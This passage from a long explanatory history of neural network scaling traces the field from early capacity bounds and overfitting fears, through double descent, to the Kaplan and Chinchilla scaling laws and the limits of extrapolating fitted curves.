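Baum and Haussler used a sharper bound for networks that make few training errors. Without its constants and logarithms, the bound suggests about ten examples per weight for 90 per cent accuracy. This matched a rule of thumb from the engineer Bernard Widrow, which Morgan and Bourlard call "Uncle Bernie's Rule". With the constants included, the bound gives about 3,300 examples per weight for a network of 100 units, which Baum and Haussler were sure was too many.

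They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed, which made the case against large networks look much stronger. For networks with one hidden layer, any learning method that uses fewer than roughly W/ε examples will sometimes fail to reach an error rate of ε, even when some setting of the weights would make no errors. But the proof only shows that such failures occur for some distributions of examples, chosen to be as difficult as possible, and speech or photographs may not be among them.

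### Local minima, small demonstrations and computing time

Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly changing its weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Many feared that it would get stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change makes the error worse even though much better weights exist. Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1996), in *What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?*, tested this on a task for which they knew the lowest achievable training error. Their networks never reached it, but networks larger than the task required sometimes came closer and did better on new data.

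Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert doubted that neural networks' success on small problems would carry over to large ones. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* examined the limits of simple networks. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert writes that people read the 1969 book as proof that neural networks were dead, although it dealt only with single-layer networks. In an epilogue to the 1988 edition, he and Minsky discussed networks with hidden layers, which researchers could now train with an algorithm called backpropagation. Most of the published successes were on toy problems, and they asked what would happen when the problems grew.

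A well-known demonstration shows why that was a fair question. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams trained a network to tell whether a string of six bits reads the same in both directions. It used only two hidden units, with weights in the ratio 1:2:4 for the three pairs of bits, so that mismatches in different pairs could not cancel out. For a string of 40 bits, the same solution needs weights whose relative sizes range from 1 to 524,288, and gradient descent would have to find all of them accurately, a difficulty that training on six bits would not reveal.

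Minsky also objected to purely numerical networks of any size. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, he called them "inherently deficient in abilities to reason well" and wanted systems that combined several ways of representing knowledge.

Researchers could find out whether the methods scaled only by experimenting with larger networks, which took a lot of computing time. Morgan and Bourlard's study of artificial data used networks with at most 128 hidden units, yet it took about a trillion operations on 1989 workstations.

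### Early results that did not fit

Morgan and Bourlard also trained networks to recognise German speech sounds, using about 27,000 short frames of speech from one person.

| Hidden units | Parameters per training frame | New frames, % right | Training frames, % right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.23 | 54.2 | 62.8 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| 50 | 2.31 | 60.6 | 73.7 |
| 200 | 9.3 | 59.6 | 86.7 |

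The largest network overfitted, as expected, but it scored only 3.1 percentage points below the best one despite having ten times as many parameters. The team had limited the overfitting by early stopping, which means checking results on separate data during training and halting when they stop improving. On one set of artificial data, where the team let training continue, the 128-unit network's score fell from 40.5 to 28.1 per cent between 5,000 and 10,000 passes through the examples. The team concluded that earlier guidelines on network size may have been too conservative.

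*Overfitting in Neural Nets* (Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, 2000) tested early stopping on seven tasks, including pronouncing English text and steering a car. It used 100 to 1,000 training examples and networks with 2 to 800 hidden units, the largest of which had about 100,000 parameters. The capacity bound gave a gap of 33 for that combination of parameters and examples. Oversized networks did worse on only three of the tasks, and the difference was so small that it took many trials to confirm. Using a network that was slightly too small usually hurt performance more than using one that was far too large.

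The team then compared the predictions of an 800-unit network during training with those of the best smaller networks. On the pronunciation task, the large network's predictions first came closest to those of the best 10-unit network, then the 25-unit, then the 50-unit. Training starts with small weights, which can express only simple patterns, and large weights take many steps to develop. Stopping early therefore gives a fairly simple model, even with a large network. The result depended on the training algorithm, since a faster one called conjugate gradient led to more overfitting.

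Peter Bartlett had already proved a theorem that supported the same conclusion. In *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important ...* (1997), he noted that networks often worked well with far fewer examples than weights. He therefore proved a bound that depends not on the number of units but on A, a limit on the sum of the absolute weights going into each unit. A unit with ten incoming weights of 0.1 and a unit with a thousand weights of 0.001 both have a sum of 1, so the bound is the same for both. The theorem applies to networks that classify most of their training examples by a clear margin. The guarantee is loose, because in a network with two layers the number of examples required grows with the sixth power of A, so doubling A multiplies it by 64. But training can keep the weights small even when a network has many parameters.

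Ten years after his warning about too many parameters, Morgan worked with Ellis to test what happens when network and data grow together. Robinson, Cook and colleagues (2000), who included Ellis, recall in *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* that they and others had worried that their networks "could not easily exploit large amounts of training data". To find out, Ellis and Morgan (1999), in *Size matters*, used recordings of American news broadcasts to train a network for every combination of four sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 hidden units) and four amounts of speech (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). Errors fell substantially across the whole range when network size and the amount of speech increased in step.

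They then doubled the network to 8,000 units, or about 2.5 million parameters, and trained it on 142 hours of speech, which took 21 days on special-purpose hardware. Combined with a second network, the larger network cut the word error rate from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent, though part of the gain came from more accurate training labels. Ellis and Morgan had already noticed diminishing returns in their largest systems. They also found that, for a fixed training time, the best ratio was about 25 training frames to each parameter.

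These results answered the practical worry but not the theoretical one, because even the 8,000-unit network satisfied Widrow's rule. The 142 hours of speech contained about 32 million frames, or 13 for every parameter. Neighbouring frames sound alike, however, so they provided less independent evidence than their number suggests. The balance between size and data still mattered fifteen years later, when Maas, Hannun and colleagues trained networks about ten times larger than usual (*Increasing Deep Neural Network Acoustic Model Size for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, 2014). With 300 hours of telephone speech, the extra size mostly improved the fit to the training recordings, but with 2,000 hours it also reduced errors on new recordings.

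The neural language model from Montreal broke Widrow's rule. In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003), the full account of that work, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained networks on 800,000 words of varied American English. Their best network had about 2.2 million parameters, almost three per training word. Its perplexity on new text was 276, against 312 for the best n-gram model, and averaging its predictions with those of a trigram model lowered it to 252. On 14 million words of news, the advantage over the best n-gram model was smaller, with a perplexity of 109 against 117. Training on the news took three weeks on 40 processors and covered the text only five times. The team lacked the computing power for a full test, but a reader could easily have taken the smaller advantage as evidence that neural networks gained little from more text.

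### Networks that memorised random labels

By the 2010s, networks with far more parameters than training examples were winning image recognition contests. A common explanation for why they did not overfit was that their structure, or techniques such as penalising large weights, kept their real capacity low. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017). They used 50,000 small photographs in ten categories and a network with 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per photograph. They trained the network once with the correct labels and once with random labels, so that a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck.

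| Labels | Training photographs, % right | New photographs, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100 | 85.8 |
| Random | 100 | 9.8 |

Random labels contain no pattern to learn, so the network must have memorised all 50,000 of them, and on new photographs it did no better than guessing. When trained on the correct labels, the same network recognised most new photographs, even though it could have memorised those labels too without learning anything about frogs or trucks. The researchers had switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting for both runs. Switching them on raised the score with correct labels only to about 89 per cent, so they can't be the main reason the network generalised.

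The experiment also shows why the capacity bound had been of so little use. A bound that depends only on the network and the number of examples has to hold for every kind of data, including photographs with random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy was 90 points, so any correct bound of this type must allow a gap of at least 90 points for this network. The same bound applies to correctly labelled photographs, where the actual gap was 14 points.

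The theorems were correct, but the capacity bound was uninformative about the tasks people cared about, and researchers mistook the lack of a guarantee for a prediction of failure. Baum and Haussler's result about unavoidable failures concerned the worst possible data, and natural photographs turned out to be much easier to learn from.

Gradient descent reached a perfect score on the training photographs even when the labels were random and there was no pattern to learn. Poor local minima, which researchers had also feared, were therefore not an obstacle for networks of this size. They had been a more realistic concern for the small networks of the 1980s.

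### Double descent

Textbooks described overfitting with a U-shaped curve. As a model grows, its error on new data first falls, because bias shrinks, and then rises, because variance grows. In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off*, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues (2019) showed that error can fall again as the model keeps growing, a pattern they called double descent.

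A linear model is the easiest place to see how it works. Suppose that there are 100 training examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, and that each correct answer includes random noise with a variance of 1. With p parameters, the average penalty on new data for having fitted the noise is p/(99 − p) if p is below 99, and 100/(p − 101) if p is above 101:

| Parameters | Penalty for fitting noise |
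|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 |

With 10 parameters, the model can't fit the noise in 100 examples, so it averages most of it out. With 100 parameters, exactly one setting fits every example. That setting often requires huge positive and negative weights, and the model's predictions swing wildly between the examples. With 1,000 parameters, infinitely many settings fit the examples perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which spreads the noise so thinly over the parameters that it does little harm to new predictions. This is consistent with Bartlett's emphasis on small weights.

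The table covers only the effect of noise. A linear model with many surplus parameters also dilutes the real pattern, so the largest model is not always the best, though it often was in Belkin's experiments with real data. On 10,000 images of handwritten digits, the error of one type of model peaked at about 10,000 parameters per output, then fell below the lowest error of any smaller model as parameters were added.

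Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same shape in modern networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2019). The peak was highest when some training labels were wrong, and it often disappeared when training was stopped early at a well-chosen point, which helps explain why Caruana's team had seen so little overfitting. Because more data takes a larger model to fit, adding data moves the peak toward larger models and can put a model of fixed size at the peak. Some medium-sized translation models did worse after training on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. An engineer who tested only one of those models might have concluded that the extra data was worthless, when the model needed to be larger.

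Classical experiments had mostly used models to the left of the peak or close to it. In that range, enlarging the model did increase test error, and the results gave little reason to expect that much larger models would do better. The dip in variance that Geman's team saw in 1992 may have been an early sign that they would, though early stopping makes it hard to interpret.

### Counting bits instead of parameters

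Double descent describes what happens but doesn't explain why a network that fits real photographs should find a useful pattern in them. Andrew Gordon Wilson argued in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that long-established theory can explain this, provided that the bound takes account of which network the training found. The earlier formula treats all K networks alike. One can instead give shorter descriptions to simpler networks before seeing the data. If the trained network has a description of b bits, the guarantee becomes

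test error ≤ training error + √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m]

Stored in full, the network trained on Zhang's 50,000 photographs takes up about 53 million bits. The guaranteed gap is then 19, which is useless because the actual gap can't exceed 1. If someone could compress the network trained on correct labels to 5,000 bits (an invented figure) without changing its answers, the guaranteed gap would be 0.19. The network trained on random labels can't be compressed that far, because it has to store 50,000 arbitrary labels from ten categories, which takes about 166,000 bits. Its guaranteed gap is above 1, as it should be. A large network can therefore have a short description if the data has a simple pattern and training tends to find it.

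Marc Finzi and colleagues applied a related argument to language models in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025). Their upper bound on the gap between training and test loss depends on the number of parameters per token, how much the loss varies from token to token, and how much accuracy the model loses when its parameters are stored with fewer bits. If developers increase parameters and text in proportion, the first quantity stays constant and the other two fall, so the bound shrinks as models grow. These explanations are after the fact, since someone has to train a model before measuring how well it compresses, but they remove the main theoretical reason for expecting large models to fail.

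### Training on each token once

The worry about overfitting always applied least to language models trained on plentiful text. Caruana's networks were trained on the same few hundred examples thousands of times, which gave them many opportunities to memorise the examples. A developer with enough text can train the model on each token just once. The model predicts each token before the developer uses it to adjust the parameters, so the loss on that token is the same as the loss on new text of the same kind. Training loss and test loss therefore stay close together, whatever the size of the model. The capacity bound doesn't apply, because it covers models chosen for their success on examples already used to train them.

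In 2003, Bengio and colleagues needed early stopping when they trained on a small collection of text, but they found no sign of overfitting on 14 million words of news, which the network read only five times. In *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019), Aran Komatsuzaki recommended replacing repeated passes over one collection with a single pass over a larger one. In his experiments, a single pass reached the same quality 1.9 to 3.3 times faster than ten passes over less text. He saw no overfitting, and the usual techniques for preventing it only slowed training.

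Some of today's language models don't have many parameters relative to their data. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, twice the ratio in Widrow's rule. Zhang's image network had only one training example for every 33 parameters.

Training on each document once doesn't rule out memorisation, because some passages appear on the web many times. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues reported finding a 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained without the duplicates reproduced training text about a tenth as often. Overfitting can also return if developers run short of new text and train on the same text many times. Even without overfitting, a larger model may improve too little to justify its cost, and researchers could find out whether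 it would only by measuring how loss falls with size.

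## 2012 to 2022: how learning curves became scaling laws

Engineers at AT&T's Bell Laboratories were already forecasting the benefit of more training data in the early 1990s, mainly to save computing time. They had many possible designs for a network that reads handwritten digits, and training just one on the full collection could take weeks. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) warned that training every design on a small sample and keeping the best could select the wrong one, because the learning curves of two designs may cross. They proposed measuring a few points on each curve and extrapolating.

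They assumed that the error on new examples falls towards a floor a as the number of training examples m grows, while the error on the training examples rises towards the same floor:

test error = a + b/m^α

training error = a − b/m^α

Adding the training and test errors gives 2a, and subtracting the training error from the test error gives 2b/m^α. Researchers can therefore use the sum to find the floor long before the test error gets close to it, and the difference to find how fast the error is approaching it. This only works if the network has been trained on the same examples many times. A language model that reads each token once has nearly the same loss on its training text as on new text, so its developers can't find the floor this way.

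Cortes and colleagues tried the method on a new version of LeNet, Bell Laboratories' digit recogniser. Using a simple formula and three measurements on smaller samples, they predicted that training on all 60,000 digits would give the new network less than half the error of the old one. The prediction justified three weeks of training, and the result agreed well with it. The capacity bounds could not provide a usable forecast like this, and one of Cortes's co-authors was Vladimir Vapnik, co-inventor of the VC dimension.

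### Power laws in four fields

In 2016 Rafal Jozefowicz and colleagues at Google published *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, which tested recurrent networks on the billion-word benchmark. The best single network reached a perplexity of 30.0, down from 51.3 for an earlier recurrent network, a 42 per cent cut that was rare by Rosenfeld's standard. Larger networks did better in these experiments, but size was only part of the reason for the improvement, since the best network had about a twentieth as many parameters as the earlier one.

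A year later, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) checked whether the pattern Baidu had seen in *Deep Speech 2* also appeared in other tasks. They trained networks on samples of each data set, roughly doubling the sample size each time, and searched for the best network size at every step. The experiments would have taken about 50 years on a single graphics processor. In every task, the error was roughly proportional to m^(−β), where m is again the amount of training data and the exponent β sets how steeply the curve falls.

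| Task | Measure | Exponent β | Removed by ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Loss | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting the next character | Loss | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translating German into English | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 26% |
| Transcribing speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 50% |
| Recognising images | Wrong first guesses | 0.309 | 51% |

Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which would remove 68 or 90 per cent of the error with each tenfold increase in data. Real networks learned much more slowly than that, and language was the slowest task. The error kept falling at the same proportional rate, but such slow improvement is easy to mistake for the start of a plateau.

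Hestness and colleagues divided a typical learning curve into three regions. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing. In image recognition with 1,000 categories, this lasted until the network had about 25 pictures per category. The power-law region comes next. Finally, the curve flattens towards an irreducible error, caused partly by faults such as wrong labels. The team produced this last region with toy problems but never reached it in a real application.

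However, a network of fixed size did level off as the data grew. A speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings and one with 6 million at around 860 hours, while one with 87 million stayed close to the trend for much longer. An engineer who had trained only the smallest network would have had good evidence that more recordings would not help.

Some apparent plateaus were mistakes in training. The word models began to do worse than the power law predicted once the training set reached 10 per cent of the benchmark's text. The team suspected poor settings, and closed much of the gap by increasing the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters). Checking the settings is a sensible way to debug a network, but a researcher who treats every departure from the power law as a mistake will be slow to notice a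 real limit on performance.

The team also found that a network's design affected the slope less than expected. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network had almost the same exponent when trained on words. Going from two layers to four in one of them raised the loss by about 1.5 per cent at every amount of data, but the curve fell just as steeply. Better designs seemed to lower the curve without making it steeper.

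### Early believers

A few researchers had bet on larger networks before anyone had fitted these curves. Ilya Sutskever had helped build the network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. In a talk on neural translation in December 2014, he argued that success was guaranteed for anyone who trained a very big network on a very big data set. He reasoned that neurons can fire only a few times in a tenth of a second, so whatever a person can do in that time must take only a few steps in sequence, and a large network with ten layers should be able to do it too. This argument makes it plausible that a suitable network exists, but it doesn't establish that training will find it or how much data that would take.

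Dario Amodei came to the same view through experiments. In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, he recalled joining Baidu ten years earlier as a newcomer to the field, giving the speech networks more layers and more data, and finding that they kept getting better. OpenAI's first GPT model, an early transformer, later convinced him that language was the place to try this on a large scale. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he also credited Sutskever with telling him that the models "just want to learn".

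Memories like these come from people who turned out to be right, and interviewers have less reason to look for people who were equally confident in methods that failed. But Sutskever gave his talk and Baidu published its measurements before the outcome was known.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, turned the view into a general claim about the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress levels off, and general methods that rely on search and learning overtake these programs because computing gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Rosenfeld's call for linguistic knowledge and Moore's call for more structured models fit the pattern.

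The essay contains no measurements and is little help in choosing among general methods. Counting n-grams was also a general method that could use as much text and computing power as anyone had, yet a trigram model's error stops falling at some point, however much text it is given. Researchers had to measure a particular kind of network to know whether it would keep improving.

### The formulas of 2020

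Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues did the work for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) at OpenAI, with guidance from Amodei. They trained transformers, a type of network Google researchers had introduced in 2017. Unlike a recurrent network, which relies on a running summary of earlier text, a transformer can draw directly on every token in its context, here 1,024 tokens. The training text was about 23 billion tokens from 20 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted for.

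Three formulas summarise the results:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076, if only the number of parameters N limits the model;
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095, if only the number of training tokens D limits it;
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, if only compute limits it and developers spend it in the best way.

C is measured in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). The measurements covered eight orders of magnitude in compute, six in parameters (from 768 to 1.5 billion) and slightly more than two in data. The claim about data was therefore based on a much narrower range than the claims about compute and parameters.

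The shape of the network hardly affected the loss. When the team changed the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 but kept the number of parameters the same, the loss changed by only a few per cent. This count leaves out the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers, because the trends were much cleaner without them.

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The effect on perplexity depends on how high the loss was to begin with. The first formula gives these figures:

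| Parameters before doubling | Loss before and after | Perplexity before and after | Cut in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.02 → 3.81 | 55.5 → 45.1 | 19% |
| 1.5 billion | 2.30 → 2.19 | 10.0 → 8.9 | 11% |
| 175 billion | 1.60 → 1.52 | 5.0 → 4.6 | 8% |

A doubling is more significant by Rosenfeld's rule of thumb than the 5 per cent fall in loss suggests, because the rule is about perplexity, which falls by more than 5 per cent in every row. Rosenfeld also measured perplexity per word, not per token. A word in this collection averages 1.4 tokens, so the cuts in perplexity per word are about 25, 15 and 11 per cent, all of which he would have found at least noteworthy. The benefit of each doubling shrinks as models improve, and the cut in perplexity per token would drop to 5 per cent when the loss reached 1, which the formula predicts at 88 trillion parameters.

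The team also compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that had previously led the field, using the same text and context length. The LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage as well as transformers of equal size, but did worse on later ones. Transformers thus did better because they made better use of distant text, the same kind of advantage that a five-gram model has over a trigram model.

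None of the three formulas includes a minimum loss above zero, although Kaplan and colleagues knew that text can't be perfectly predictable. They estimated where their trends would have to break down. Under their recommendations for allocating compute, the amount of training text grew so slowly that the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the lowest loss predicted to be possible with that much text. The two predictions met at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with a loss of about 1.7. Kaplan and colleagues warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and speculated that transformers might by then have extracted all the reliable information in text.

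The best-known advocates of scaling had therefore also published a possible end point. By the formula from the first section, training the larger DeepSeek-V4 model took about ten times as much compute as that point required. The formulas' predictions collided largely because the team recommended increasing training text slowly as compute grew. If text instead grows with the square root of compute, the data formula gives a loss proportional to C^(−0.0475). That is almost the same slope as the compute formula's C^(−0.050), so the two curves stay close together over a very wide range of compute.

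### GPT-2 and GPT-3 as tests

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the top of the range the formulas covered. OpenAI tested four sizes of the model on LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. Perplexity fell from 35 for the smallest model to 8.6 for the largest. The best earlier result was 99.8. The largest model was still underfitting its training text, so it had room to improve.

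GPT-3, which followed in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as any model used to fit the formulas. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced it, reported that loss had continued along the predicted curve for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. Perplexity on the LAMBADA benchmark fell from 8.6 for GPT-2 to 3.0 for GPT-3.

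As models grew, particular skills improved much less regularly than loss did. Given a few worked examples, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems only about half the time, while the full model got almost every one right. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the full model did no better than guessing. Nobody could have predicted from a loss curve which of these skills the model would gain.

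OpenAI repeated the exercise with GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted a power law with a floor to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then used it to predict GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code. The prediction, made shortly after training began and without any results from the run, was highly accurate. Because OpenAI chose which forecast to publish, this is weaker evidence than a series of forecasts registered in advance, but it is a very long extrapolation.

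### The advocates' mistake

Based on their 2020 formulas, Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". Developers followed the advice and trained most of the large models of 2020 and 2021 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

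The team based its advice to favour larger models over more data on how quickly loss falls during training, because larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this advice seems to conflict with the team's own exponents, which imply that doubling the data lowers the loss by 6 per cent and doubling the parameters lowers it by only 5. Those exponents, however, describe models limited by only one factor at a time.

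Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that the advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. A model that was too small lacked capacity, and one that was too large used up the budget before it had been trained on enough text, so each budget had a best size in between. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, the model and the amount of text should therefore each be 3.2 times larger.

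DeepMind's researchers attributed part of the difference to the learning rate, which engineers gradually lower during training. A model predicts best after the rate has come down. The earlier team had used one long schedule for all its runs and measured the loss partway through, while the rate was still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Other causes may matter more. Later work by Porian and colleagues, cited in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026), traced the discrepancy to how the teams counted the computation in the network's last layer, how they started training and whether they tuned settings for each model size.

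DeepMind also fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, A/N^α is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. Enlarging the model shrinks only the second term. If the amount of text stays the same, the third term soon exceeds the second, and the loss approaches a floor of E + B/D^β, which more text would lower.

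To test the result, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), % right | 60.0 | 67.6 |
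| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench), average % right | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| Harder reading comprehension (RACE-h), % right | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| Questions about everyday physics (PIQA), % right | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Even people who believed in scaling had underestimated the returns to more text. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks in BIG-bench, and it took much less compute to run. DeepMind had also changed the training algorithm and slightly changed the mixture of text, which could have affected the results, and the comparison covers only one pair of large models. Still, Hoffmann and colleagues had predicted the outcome before training Chinchilla.

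### Correcting the correction

The published formula also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues extracted 240 of DeepMind's results from a chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its point. The formula fitted these results badly. It also implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had used 20, the figure supported by its other two methods.

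There were two causes. First, the paper had rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. Second, the program that searched for the best fit had stopped too early because DeepMind had averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the published margins of error, which were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

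| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's fit, unrounded | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Corrected fit | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The corrected fit supports the same practical recommendation of about 20 tokens per parameter, but it raises the estimated loss floor from 1.69 to 1.82. This lowers the estimate of how much further Chinchilla's loss could have fallen from about 0.23 to 0.16, a difference of almost a third between two fits to largely the same experiments.

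The corrected formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much researchers lost by following the earlier advice. It describes DeepMind's text and tokens, so its figures for other companies' models, such as Microsoft and Nvidia's MT-NLG, are only illustrative.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.059 | 0.132 | 2.009 |
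| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.040 | 0.137 | 1.995 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

MT-NLG was three times the size of GPT-3, but the formula gives it a loss only 0.014 lower. It scored 76.6 per cent on LAMBADA, against 76.2 for GPT-3. The gain was small because the models were trained on too little text, but anyone who judged scaling by the size of the largest model could reasonably have concluded in early 2022 that it had stopped working.

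### From loss to abilities

The same table shows that loss is a poor guide to a model's ability. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 below Gopher's, which is a cut in perplexity of about 2.5 per cent that Rosenfeld would have ignored. Yet Chinchilla scored almost 8 points higher on the exam questions and 11 points higher on BIG-bench. Some of that gain may come from DeepMind's other changes, but nobody could have predicted the scores from the loss.

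Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that test scores are hard to predict partly because of how researchers mark multiple-choice tests. A program typically compares the probabilities that the model gives to the answers and counts the most probable one as its choice. Suppose that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.01, and that a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The larger model gives the right answer twice the probability but fails the question. Forecasting the score therefore requires forecasting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

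The team checked this with five families of models and twelve well-known tests. On one set of science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability rose with compute, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When the researchers compared the right answer with the other options, that share fell to about 40 per cent, and marking answers as right or wrong weakened the link further. Some of the irregularity in test scores therefore comes from the marking rather than from sudden changes in the models.

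Other irregularities are harder to explain away. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related scores to loss. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores jumped suddenly, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as loss fell. Details of the experiment could also change the pattern. Scores on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same training text.

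A task may show no trend because the models tested were too similar. Lourie and colleagues found this for one set of yes-or-no questions, where a trend appeared once the models covered a wider range of losses. The researchers behind the original 46 tasks had also reported that averages over dozens of tasks are steadier than results on single tasks. It is therefore safer to predict that a larger model will be better overall than to predict which tasks it will be able to do.

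### How far a fitted curve can be trusted

Even a forecast of loss becomes less certain the further it extends. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calculates how errors affect forecasts from a power law fitted without a floor. Suppose a laboratory measures the loss at three budgets, each ten times the last, and extends the fitted line to a budget 10,000 times the largest. If the largest run's loss is 1 per cent too high, perhaps because of poor tuning, the forecast will be about 2.8 per cent too high. For a loss of 2, that is an error of 0.06, more than twice the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla in the table. Estimating the floor as well adds more uncertainty, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out, and a change in the training text can alter the curve itself.

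Many developers now make the problem worse by training all their test models at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The loss from limited size and the loss from limited data then shrink together, so researchers can't separate them by fitting a curve. Kricheli and colleagues trained about 1,900 small models to measure the effect. On text from Wikipedia, a fit to models trained at a narrow range of ratios implied that the best model size grows with compute to the power 0.36, while a fit to models that varied size and the amount of text independently implied 0.68. This gap comes only from the choice of experiments, yet it is wider than the gap between OpenAI's estimate (0.73) and DeepMind's (about 0.5). Varied designs predicted new results better in 97 per cent of comparisons. But the models had at most 77 million parameters, and the advantage did not appear consistently when the team re-analysed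 published runs with larger models.

Fitted curves can also be too optimistic. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that a standard power law predicted lower losses than larger models reached in experiments that mixed text of different quality and repeated some of it. The paper's alternative formula, fitted to models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, stayed accurate up to 7 billion. Developers who run short of good text and have to repeat it should therefore expect smaller gains than the older curves predict.

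### Where the exponents come from

For years nobody could explain the exponents' values. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the exponent for data from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. In the best case, the remaining uncertainty falls towards its floor as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which they describe as n^(−β).

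Correlations measured from P tokens contain random noise of about 1/√P, so a model can detect a link between tokens n apart only if the link's strength, n^(−β), is larger than the noise. The greatest usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model makes good use of everything within a distance n, its loss falls towards the floor as n^(−γ), so at the greatest usable distance it falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

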